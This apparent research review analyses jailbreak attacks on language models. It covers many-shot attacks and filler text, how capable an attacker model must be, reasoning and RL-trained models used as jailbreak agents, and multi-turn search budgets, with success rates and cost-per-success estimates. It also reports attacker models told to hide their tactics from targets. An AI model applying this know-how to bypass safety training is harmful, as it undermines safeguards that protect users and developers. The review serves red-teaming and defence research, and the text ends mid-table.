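A helpful-only model only partly solves this problem. Jailbreaking the target is worthwhile only when it can answer a question that the attacker's own models can't, and in that situation the attacker is least able to write demonstrations on the same subject. The attacker would then have to use demonstrations from other subjects.

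### Do demonstrations from other topics work?

Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests after showing it demonstrations from other categories. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception. The target apparently learns to comply with harmful requests in general only when the demonstrations are varied.

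Deception was a favourable case. When the researchers repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, mismatched demonstrations worked less well for most of them, although success still rose steadily as the researchers added more. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might become a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests. Their results make that plausible, but they tested four broad categories of misuse and measured only whether the target model complied. They didn't test whether it would answer accurately on a specialised subject the attacker knew nothing about.

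Varied demonstrations can save an attacker money because the same set can be reused across topics. Reuse spreads the set's fixed cost over more requests, and leaving the set unchanged also keeps the discount for prompt caching. However, a reused set succeeds less often on some topics, and the break-even point is sensitive to the success rate. A general-purpose set can therefore be cheap to prepare per request and still cost more per success than one written for the topic.

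*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the finding about narrow sets. The researchers gave models eight examples of reckless advice on either personal finance or extreme sports, then asked harmless questions. On the 35 questions unrelated to either subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the finance examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were below 1.5%.

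This outcome differs from a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues measured whether bad advice spread to innocent questions, whereas Anil and colleagues measured whether the target would answer questions it should refuse. A model could easily pick up a reckless tone from eight examples and still refuse a dangerous request. Still, Liu and colleagues' result shows that narrow examples can have broad effects on some models.

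### Getting by with fewer demonstrations

Anil and colleagues found that combining their attack with another black-box technique raised the rate of harmful responses at every prompt length they tried, so a shorter prompt could be as effective as a longer one. In the HarmBench tests, combining the attack with other methods raised its success rate from 31% to around 40%. Adding a white-box attack helped greatly when the prompt had no demonstrations, but much less in longer prompts.

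The choice of demonstrations also matters. In the HarmBench tests, the attack worked better when the demonstrations came from the same category as the request, especially when there were few of them. *PANDAS* (2025) describes an attack that modifies and selects its demonstrations, and reports success rates above 60% against Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, using 64 demonstrations.

Research on ordinary tasks suggests that choosing demonstrations carefully matters less as prompts get longer. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compares selected and random demonstrations on the open model Qwen2.5-72B. With 128 demonstrations, selection improved accuracy by almost 16 points on one dataset but by less than 2 on the other three. With 1,024, the gains were generally smaller, possibly because even a random set of that size contains enough information.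 If attacks behave the same way, selection is most useful when the context window is small or tokens are expensive.

Tailoring the demonstrations to each request costs more because the set can't be fully reused. For ordinary tasks, *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes keeping one large set in the cache and adding a few demonstrations similar to each new question. This matched or beat the best selection methods for as little as a tenth of the inference cost. The saving may not carry over to jailbreaks, where safety training works against the demonstrations. But a cost estimate may be too high if it treats every many-shot prompt as either fully reusable or fully tailored.

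*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that even repeated demonstrations or random filler text can get past safety training. This suggests that the content of the demonstrations matters less than the effort of writing them implies.

### Do the old numbers hold for newer models?

Many-shot attacks have worked less well on later commercial models than the figures from 2024 suggest. Chen and colleagues reported success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also varied the number of demonstrations on two other models. Even with 256 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Claude 2.0 had answered between 39% and 73% of malicious requests with fewer than 256 demonstrations.

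Small open models remained much easier targets. In the HarmBench tests, the attack reached 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but it is unclear how many demonstrations produced these figures. The main results table lists both under 32 demonstrations, while the text says the rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations on the Llama model and rose to 39.5% on the Qwen model as demonstrations increased from 32 to 256. The 32-shot label on the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore uncertain too.

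The small models were more vulnerable than the large ones in these results, the opposite of what model size alone would suggest. Safety training is a likely reason. Anthropic briefed other developers on the attack before publishing it, and *PANDAS* notes that some later models have had safety training aimed at long-context attacks. The newer models were still vulnerable to a different attack, Crescendo, which in the same tests succeeded on 46% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

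More demonstrations don't always help. The Llama model's success rate peaked at 64 demonstrations in tests by Chen and colleagues, and *PANDAS* also reports that longer prompts sometimes did worse. One suggested cause is safety training that focused on attacks of a particular length. A single power law could not describe such a curve, because a power law never changes direction.

Liu and colleagues tested even newer models, but only for whether bad advice spread to harmless questions. They found a clear effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, and none on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. On Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them. In longer prompts the model refused more often and the effect weakened, so paying for more demonstrations would have made the attack less effective.

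## Do the demonstrations have to be harmful or carefully chosen?

Demonstrations do not always have to be harmful or carefully chosen. Kim and colleagues found that harmless questions, one example repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless placeholder text could get some models to answer harmful requests. But the results varied widely between models, and most of the prompts also opened with an instruction urging the model to misbehave. Tests on newer models suggest that harmful, varied demonstrations still help the attacker.

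### The experiments

Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on six open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. Each prompt had an instruction at the top, then up to 128,000 tokens of demonstrations or other filler, then a harmful request. They used 50 requests after discarding any that models had answered without an attack. They repeated each test with five random orderings of the examples, and GPT-4o judged the responses. All five runs used the same 50 requests, so the spread between runs shows the effect of ordering but not of the choice of requests.

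Most of the demonstrations came from public datasets of harmful questions and answers. The researchers built three sets that each filled the 128,000 tokens: 128 demonstrations of about 1,000 tokens, 512 of about 250, and 2,048 of about 60.

They also compared three opening instructions. One asked the model to be a helpful assistant, one used role-play to tell it that its restrictions were off, and one was a jailbreak prompt already in circulation. They used the role-play version in all later comparisons because it showed the changes in success most clearly.

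### Success rose, fell and rose again

The table shows the ASR on two of the models, using the set of 512 harmful demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Tokens (approx.) | Llama 3.1 70B, role-play | Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary instruction | Qwen2.5 7B, role-play | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 250 | 47% | 0% | 21% | 2% |
| 2 | 500 | 49% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
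| 8 | 2,000 | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 85% | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Kim and colleagues describe three phases: models are vulnerable at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, attack success then declines, and it rebounds near the maximum context length. The strong rebound occurred on only two of the six models, although they regard the pattern as common to the models they tested. With the same demonstrations and the role-play instruction, success at full length was 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, 4% on Qwen2.5 72B and 14% on Qwen2.5 14B.

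How well the attack worked with few demonstrations depended on the instruction. With the ordinary instruction, success stayed at 2% or below on every model until the prompt held more than 64 demonstrations. The circulating jailbreak prompt succeeded on 87% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B with no demonstrations, but adding 32 cut that to 2%. Perhaps the extra text weakened the instruction by separating it from the request, but the experiments didn't test this.

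An attacker who can use such an instruction may therefore have little reason to fill the context window. On Llama 3.1 70B, the role-play instruction with a single demonstration of about 1,000 tokens succeeded 61% of the time, and 128 demonstrations of that length succeeded 88% of the time. The short prompt used about 1,600 tokens of demonstrations per success, and the long one used about 145,000.

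### Number of demonstrations or length of prompt?

Anil and colleagues expressed their scaling law in terms of the number of demonstrations, but in their experiments more demonstrations also meant a longer prompt. Kim and colleagues could vary the number while keeping the prompt length the same because their three sets had demonstrations of different sizes.

At the full 128,000 tokens, the number of demonstrations made little difference on Llama 3.1 70B. The attack's success rate was 88% with 128 long demonstrations, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 92%, 87% and 64%. With 128 medium demonstrations, which took up only 32,000 tokens, the success rate on Llama was 4%. The researchers concluded that context length matters more than the number of demonstrations, and these figures support that conclusion at the maximum length.

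The conclusion doesn't hold for shorter prompts. With about 8,000 tokens of demonstrations, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 6% of the time with 8 long demonstrations, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift in when the decline begins. But for an attacker, it means the choice of demonstrations can matter a great deal in a prompt one-sixteenth of the maximum size.

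### Harmless, repeated and meaningless filler

The researchers then replaced the harmful demonstrations with other material. The next table shows the ASR with about 128,000 tokens of each kind of material, always with the role-play instruction.

| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful questions and answers | 85% | 87% | 14% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% | 1% |
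| Varied harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% | 4% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79% | 4% | 0% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Ordinary essays | 15% | 68% | 16% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% | 12% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 18% | 27% |

None of these fillers got above 13% on the other three models at this length.

On Llama 3.1 70B, placeholder text in imitation Latin did better than real harmful demonstrations, and one harmless example repeated 512 times did equally well. Results with repeated examples varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for harmful examples and 16 for harmless ones, so success may depend on which example the attacker repeats.

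On Qwen2.5 7B, content mattered much more. Swapping harmful demonstrations for meaningless ones in the same question-and-answer format cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 10%, and repeating a single example was almost useless. Varied harmless questions still worked 71% of the time, and essays worked 68% of the time. On this model, the attack seems to require filler that is meaningful and varied, but not necessarily harmful.

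On the 70B Llama model, harmless examples generally worked better than harmful ones in short prompts but worse at full length. A single harmless example raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, while a single harmful one raised it to 47%. At full length, the success rate was 33% with harmless examples and 85% with harmful ones. The full-length result contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that harmless examples worked better on the Llama models at every context length.

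They also tested a commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off. It answered 14% of the requests with no examples and 31% with 512 varied harmful examples. With 512 copies of one harmless example, it answered only 3%, so the repetition made the attack less effective on this model.

### Can an attacker skip the selection?

These experiments only partly support the claim that attackers don't need harmful or carefully chosen demonstrations. Kim and colleagues tested harmless and meaningless filler only with the role-play instruction, which was itself an attack. Their results show that filler can strengthen a prompt that already urges misbehaviour, but not that a long harmless document alone makes a model stop refusing. With the ordinary instruction, they reported results only for harmful demonstrations, which had a large effect on just two models, both at the maximum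 length.

The conclusion is also limited because all six models are open models from 2024, and results differed greatly between them. At full length, meaningless prose succeeded on 95% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B but on only 5% against Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may explain why harmful demonstrations failed on the 8B version. Kim and colleagues also tested the 8B model before instruction tuning, when it was more vulnerable to harmful demonstrations and resisted harmless ones. After tuning, the harmful ones worked less well and the harmless ones better, as one might expect if the training had covered only harmful demonstrations.

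### The dispute over variety

Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations from several categories transferred to a new category much better than demonstrations from a single category. Kim and colleagues compared their mixed set of 512 demonstrations with six single-topic sets and found no consistent advantage for the mixed set. At full length on Llama 3.1 70B, attacks using the mixed set succeeded 85% of the time, while those using single-topic sets ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for criminal activities.

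A spread that wide suggests that topic matters, even though no topic was best on every model. The set on psychological harm was the weakest of the six on Qwen2.5 7B, at 46%, but the strongest on Qwen2.5 14B, at 72%. Discrimination was the weakest set on both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B, and it was also the topic that failed to transfer in the experiment by Anil and colleagues.

Anil and colleagues removed the request's own category from the demonstrations to see whether the attack still worked. Kim and colleagues instead tested demonstrations on each topic against the same 50 requests, so a single-topic set could match some of them. A narrow set could do well in that test and still fail on a subject it doesn't cover.

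Kim and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their public examples may have been less novel to the models than the ones Anil and colleagues generated with a helpful-only model. If a model's safety training included the examples, it may have learned to refuse when they appear in a prompt. Kim and colleagues add that the attack would be less practical if it needed novel examples.

Results from *PANDAS* fit this idea. Its baseline was an ordinary many-shot attack with freshly generated demonstrations, which succeeded on 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations and 45% with 64. Kim and colleagues used public examples on the same model and recorded 0% with either number of demonstrations. But the two studies used different requests and judges, and *PANDAS* counted a request as a success if any of three attempts worked, so novelty is only one possible reason for the gap.

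Some of Kim and colleagues' data suggest otherwise. For their single-topic sets, they used an uncensored model to answer questions from datasets that lacked answers. Those sets contained some new material, yet they almost never succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. A direct test would compare equal numbers of public and newly written demonstrations on one model, matched for topic and length, with the same requests and judge.

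Part of the wider disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Anil and colleagues fitted their scaling law to the log-probability of harmful responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that this measure improved steadily as they added demonstrations while the ASR stayed near zero, so a model can follow a smooth scaling law even when the attack fails. They also point out that log-probability tends to improve with almost any longer context, so an improvement is weak evidence that the model is learning to misbehave. However, Anil and colleagues did find a rising ASR on Claude 2.0, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

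### Imitation or weaker safety?

Many-shot attacks may work because the target imitates the pattern in the prompt, so that after many harmful answers it gives another. Alternatively, the target's safety behaviour may become less reliable in any long context, perhaps because most safety training uses short conversations.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by replacing the harmful demonstrations with harmless text of the same length. Success should fall if the target is imitating the demonstrations and stay about the same if length is responsible. The test would need an ordinary opening instruction, so that only the filler could affect refusals. It would also need to check that the target can still do harmless tasks at that length, because a model that handles long prompts poorly may neither refuse nor give a useful answer.

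The experiments by Kim and colleagues come close to this test, apart from the instruction, and their results don't fit either explanation neatly. On Llama 3.1 70B, meaningless prose worked, which suggests that length matters, but essays of the same length succeeded only 15% of the time. Kim and colleagues propose that the target learns a general tendency to answer, regardless of the subject. This could explain why harmless questions and answers work, since they repeatedly show an assistant complying, but not why meaningless prose works, since it contains no questions or answers.

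When Chen and colleagues added harmful demonstrations, they measured a gradual shift inside two small models. This is consistent with imitation, but they didn't test harmless demonstrations, so either the harmful content or the extra length could have caused the shift.

### Tests on newer models

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the examples matters. They gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash eight examples each time and varied how many were harmful. In the text version of the attack, the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 12% with two harmful examples to 36% with eight. On Gemini, it rose from 17% to 40%.

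More varied examples also worked better, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings. When all eight examples were harmful, drawing them from eight categories instead of one raised the success rate from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues explain these results with a formula for the odds that the model is in a harmful mode and not a safe one:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = L_0 + k\left[r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\right]$$

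$L_0$ is the starting value, $k$ is the number of examples, and $r$ is the share that are harmful. Each harmful example adds $\alpha$ to the starting value on average, and each benign one subtracts $\beta$. More examples help the attacker only if $r\alpha$ is greater than $(1-r)\beta$. On GPT-5.4, two harmful and six benign examples did about as well as no examples (12% and 11%), which implies that three benign examples roughly cancelled one harmful one.

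Under this formula, benign examples can only weaken the attack, yet a single harmless example made it far more effective on Llama 3.1 70B. The difference may be in what the examples show. Zhang and colleagues treat benign examples as demonstrations of safe behaviour, such as refusals, while Kim and colleagues used examples of an assistant answering ordinary questions.

Their study supports the idea that models imitate the examples in short prompts, but it doesn't replicate the many-shot attack. It used at most 12 examples, and the researchers also altered the examples and the final request with a technique meant to weaken refusals. The requests included some fairly mild categories, such as unauthorised legal or financial advice.

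One test in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of adding long, harmless text to a prompt. The researchers inserted an openly harmful request into unrelated text from books and asked 15 models to describe the procedure in the inserted material. With no book text, none of the models fully carried out any of the 100 requests. On average, they fully carried out 4% of the requests with 16,000 tokens and 5% with 64,000.

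The models behind those averages differed widely. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% at both lengths, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%. Some models may also have looked safer than they were because they overlooked the request. In a matching test with harmless requests, one small open model found the right request only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. That is half the length at which Kim and colleagues saw the rebound, so these results don't rule out a similar rebound in longer prompts.

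*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, at lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. With more random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the abstract or by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing most of the tasks.

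The drop in refusals barely helped an attacker using Grok 4 Fast, because by 200,000 tokens the agent could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the extra refusals were unrelated to safety training. The refusal rate alone can therefore make a long-context attack look more or less effective than it is.

### What filler saves

Using meaningless text, which costs nothing to write, saves little money. At GPT-4.1-mini's prices, generating 512 demonstrations of 250 tokens each costs about 20 cents, as much as sending the resulting 128,000-token prompt four times.

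A lower success rate can cancel that saving. At the same prices and with Qwen2.5 7B's success rates, input would cost about 6 cents per success with harmful demonstrations and 51 cents with meaningless questions and answers. With Llama 3.1 70B's success rates, meaningless prose would be slightly cheaper than harmful demonstrations, at 5.4 cents per success compared with 6.0.

An attacker with a fixed token budget can also add harmless context to each attempt or use the tokens for more attempts without it (repeated sampling). *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* reports that including some context worked better, though it calculated this from measured success rates instead of running attacks to a budget. It also found that unrelated text had much less effect than text on the same subject as the request.

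## How capable must the attacker model be?

An attacker model generally needs to be about as capable as its target, and preferably more capable. Across more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But general ability isn't the only factor, since some strong models refuse to act as attackers or do it badly, and researchers have trained small models to attack much larger ones.

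An automated conversation usually calls the attacker model at every turn. Those calls cost very little if a small model on the attacker's own computer is capable enough. An attacker who needs a leading commercial model has to pay the provider's prices and get past the model's safety training.

### The capability-gap study

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025, revised 2026), Panfilov and colleagues tested how attack success depends on the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's and target's scores on a general benchmark. They used models of many sizes from several families. Their four attack methods included Crescendo, in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it). They used the first 50 requests in HarmBench and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 25 attempts succeeded.

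An attacker's success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects.

To calculate the gap, the researchers converted both scores to log-odds. If the attacker answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and the target answers a share $t$, then

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This scale gives more weight to differences near the top of the benchmark. For example, going from 80% to 90% correct counts for twice as much as going from 50% to 60%.

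The median curve that they fitted to the results is

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73 \times \text{gap} - 0.79$$

When the two models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the right side of the formula is −0.79, which gives an ASR of about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target scores 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, the right side is −2.34, and the ASR is about 9%. The table lists these and other values.

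| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR over 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | +0.90 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.81 | 65% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.62 | 0.90 | −1.71 | 2% |

An attacker only as capable as its target therefore succeeds on fewer than half the requests. To reach half against a target that scores 0.80, an attacker would need a score of about 0.86.

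Each pair's result is imprecise because it rests on only 50 requests. If the true success rate is 31%, chance alone could move the measured rate by 13 percentage points in either direction. The trend across hundreds of pairs is much more reliable.

### What a stronger attacker is worth

Suppose an attacker makes all 25 attempts on each request. An ASR of 31% then works out to about 80 attempts per success, and an ASR of 9% to about 280. Replacing the model that scores 0.62 with the one that scores 0.80 would therefore lower the cost per success as long as each attempt cost less than about three and a half times as much.

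Each attempt also includes the price of calling the target and usually a judge, so a stronger attacker model can be worth using even if it costs many times more than a weaker one. As an invented example, suppose the target and judge together cost 1 cent per attempt, the weaker attacker model costs 0.1 cents, and the weaker model needs about 3.5 times as many attempts. The stronger model would then be worth using at any price up to about 2.9 cents per attempt, or 29 times the price of the weaker one. The weaker model's extra attempts also give the target's provider more chances to notice the attack.

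The curve describes success within 25 attempts, so it can't show whether a weak attacker would catch up if it were allowed hundreds.

The tool that Russinovich and colleagues built for Crescendo used GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages, and Panfilov and colleagues believe that the method's original results owed much to that choice. If they are right, the published success rates apply to Crescendo with a GPT-4 attacker, and someone who runs the same procedure with a small open model should expect lower ones.

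A model worth jailbreaking is usually more capable than the models a jailbreaker already controls, so jailbreakers often face the unfavourable cases in the table. They could use another leading commercial model as the attacker, but its developer will have trained it to refuse harmful work.

### What the curve leaves out

Early Llama models did not fit the pattern, so capability scores alone don't determine how hard a target is to break. Developers can train two equally capable models to very different standards of safety, and the formula doesn't account for that difference. The curve is also a median, so it describes a typical target better than any particular one.

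MMLU-Pro is a stand-in for the skills an attacker uses. It tests academic knowledge and reasoning, but an attacker has to plan a conversation and persuade. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with scores on the benchmark's social science questions, which fits the idea that persuasion matters. They urge developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. However, scores on psychology or economics questions are indirect evidence of an ability to persuade.

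The benchmark also becomes less informative when both models score near the top. Models that score 0.88 and 0.90 differ by two questions in a hundred, yet the formula predicts an ASR of 24% when the lower-scoring model attacks the other, compared with 31% for equal models. A few badly written questions could produce a score gap of that size.

The study also forecasts that human red-teamers' attacks will gradually stop working if their capability stays fixed while models keep improving. The forecast extrapolates from a curve fitted to models attacking other models. People can collaborate, learn from one another's attacks and use software, including attacker models, so a fixed score may describe them poorly. The forecast is still a reason to test whether manual red-teaming is losing its value.

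### Does the attack need a strong judge?

The judge that guides an attack, which is separate from the one that decides the published ASR, can also pick the best prompt at the end. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger judge was better at picking the best prompt but didn't increase the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within 25 attempts. The attacker models apparently found working prompts about as often with a weaker judge, but that judge was worse at identifying them.

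An attacker who can check all 25 answers may therefore be able to save money on the judge. Under the formula of Ehghaghi and colleagues, a judge that is as large as the target and reads 2,000 tokens for every 250-token reply accounts for almost 90% of the two models' combined computation. A judge one-tenth the size would cut the combined computation by 80%.

Some of the savings from a weak judge would be lost, because someone has to read the answers or pay for a better judge to check them once at the end. A weak judge's errors may also waste calls to the target model or end the search too soon. An attacker who can try only one prompt on a closely monitored system would still benefit from a judge that is good at choosing which prompt to try.

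### When the attacker model refuses

Safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues removed these refusals using about 1,500 harmful examples, almost six times as many as a 256-shot prompt contains. Their attacks therefore also depended on curated data.

A many-shot attacker sends the demonstrations to the target with every attempt. An attacker who uses examples to prepare a model doesn't have to include them in later prompts, so their cost does not grow with the number of attempts.

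Generating 1,500 examples would cost about 65 cents at GPT-4.1-mini's output price, assuming each is 270 tokens long, like a typical many-shot demonstration. As with demonstrations, the attacker would have to find a model willing to write the examples and then check what it wrote. A ready-made helpful-only model would avoid much of this work.

Removing refusals also means that the capability curve measures how well models attack when they don't refuse, so an unmodified model with the same MMLU-Pro score could do much worse.

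### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, left the attackers' safety training in place. They tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and gave each a harmful goal and a set of instructions. Each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, without further human help. The target could see the conversation but not the attacker's reasoning.

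The researchers used 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and poison. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5 for harm, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A request counted as broken only if a reply reached 5, which they reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The paper's main result is an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each conversation had ten turns, so a request had up to 360 target calls in which to succeed. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats the figure without this explanation, and a reader could easily mistake it for the success rate of a typical attack.

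The attackers' results differed widely. In the table, a request counts as broken if the attacker reached the top score against any of the nine targets. The last two columns are based on the 6,300 target replies that each attacker received.

| Attacker model | Requests broken | Average harm score | Replies that were refusals | Target calls per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 20% | 100 |
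| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 16% | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 13% | 126 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 32% | 700 |

Even these figures overstate how reliable the attackers were. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, whichever model attacked it. The combined results for all the targets imply that each attacker succeeded in at most about 60% of its conversations, and probably in far fewer.

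Qwen3 235B failed as an attacker because it often revealed its tactics to the target, despite instructions to hide them, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder version of this problem. After a successful jailbreak, it often acknowledged the jailbreak, cited ethical or safety concerns and stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to stop once it had an answer. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average harm score even though it succeeded on slightly fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1.

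An attacker model that stops after one success saves calls if the attacker wants only one answer. But if that answer is incomplete, the attacker may have to start another conversation. In this study, all the attacker models except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest score before the tenth turn, and longer conversations did not improve the success rate.

### Is it the reasoning that helps?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that advanced reasoning is essential to these results. In their control experiment, DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, received the same instructions, and only 4 of 900 target replies reached the top score. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is informative because DeepSeek built both models from the same base and V3 rarely refuses the attacker's role, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

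Still, one control model can't establish that reasoning is necessary. The average harm score was 0.89 for the targets of DeepSeek-V3, the control, and 0.55 for those of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. The control covered only about ten of the requests, so the comparison is rough, but reasoning was clearly not sufficient. Other designs didn't require it either. GPT-4, which had no reasoning training, ran Crescendo successfully using a procedure that determined when it should go back and try again. A reasoning model may do some of the planning that would otherwise have to be built into the attack.

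That would save programming but still require human skill. Attacker models given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The full instructions, which the researchers refined through extensive testing, explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasion strategies. The attackers mostly used these strategies and added little of their own. The paper describes jailbreaking by this method as "an inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". This is plausible for someone who already has good instructions, but less so for someone who has to write them.

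The researchers also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable reasoning models get better at breaking other models' safeguards. The capability-gap study supports that claim more strongly than their own experiment, which compared only four attackers and didn't rank them by capability.

Some of their results also suggest that the target's safety training matters. Llama 3.1 70B, an older and generally weaker model, gave top-scoring answers to 33% of the requests. The rate was 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. If capability alone determined resistance, Llama should have been the easiest of the three to break.

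### Small models trained to attack

The capability curve uses a model's general ability to predict how well it attacks. A model trained specifically for attacks could do better than the curve predicts.

*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes how Li and colleagues trained "investigator agents" to find inputs that make a target model behave in a chosen way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to the survey, even investigators with about 1 billion parameters could jailbreak much larger models. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop.

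*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to produce an attacker that accepts any goal described in ordinary language, including kinds of goals absent from its training. The training improved the model's attacks for such goals, and the attacks worked against several targets. The cost of training such an attacker could be spread over many different requests.

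Other researchers have trained attackers for whole conversations. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) first trains the attacker model on example red-teaming dialogues, which weakens the model's own safety constraints and teaches it the required format. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker explores several branches of a conversation with the target and drops those that go off topic.

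*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) starts by training the attacker model on single prompts, because the model must first overcome its tendency to refuse the task. It then trains the model on conversations, where it learns to escalate and respond to the target. Successful attacks are rare early on, so the method also rewards other qualities to give the model something to learn from. Another version alternates between training the attacker and training the target, so each learns from the other's progress. Defenders can therefore use the same training to make a target harder to break.

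These methods weaken the case for treating a benchmark score as a minimum requirement for an attacker. By the formula of Panfilov and colleagues, training that raised a model's ASR against a target from 9% to 31% would be equivalent to raising its MMLU-Pro score from 0.62 to 0.80. It is less clear how often training achieves that much. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* leaves open how the original model's size and safety training affect the result, so a large model might gain at least as much as a small one. In that case, capability would still matter among trained attackers.

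Training the attacker model also requires many practice attempts before the first real attack, each with a reply from some target and a verdict from a judge. If the practice target is an open model on the attacker's own computer, the provider of the real target sees none of these attempts, but the attacker then depends on the learned skills working on a different model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that training costs \$500 and raises the ASR from 9% to 31%, and that a full set of attempts on one request costs \$0.25 with or without training. The training would break even after about 820 requests. A testing team that checks every new version of a system could recover the cost quickly, but someone with a single question would do better to pay for a stronger attacker model.

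## How much of multi-turn success comes from a larger search budget?

A larger search budget accounts for about half of the reported success of some multi-turn attacks and almost none of the success of others. In one set of tests on GPT-5, cutting the budget from 50 target calls to 10 removed 57% of one attack's successes and 44% of another's, but none of Crescendo's. The choice of judge changed some results even more. It is less clear whether the turns themselves help or mainly give the attacker more tries.

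### Five attacks on two budgets

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. They ran five attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, with Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker model and GPT-4o as the judge. Each conversation could last up to five turns. The abundant setting allowed 50 interactions per request and the limited setting allowed 10. An interaction is one call to the target model plus the attacker and judge calls around it.

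The limited setting also ruled out restarts and allowed fewer retries and prepared plans, so the extra budget added different things to each attack.

| Attack | How it builds a conversation | What the abundant setting adds |
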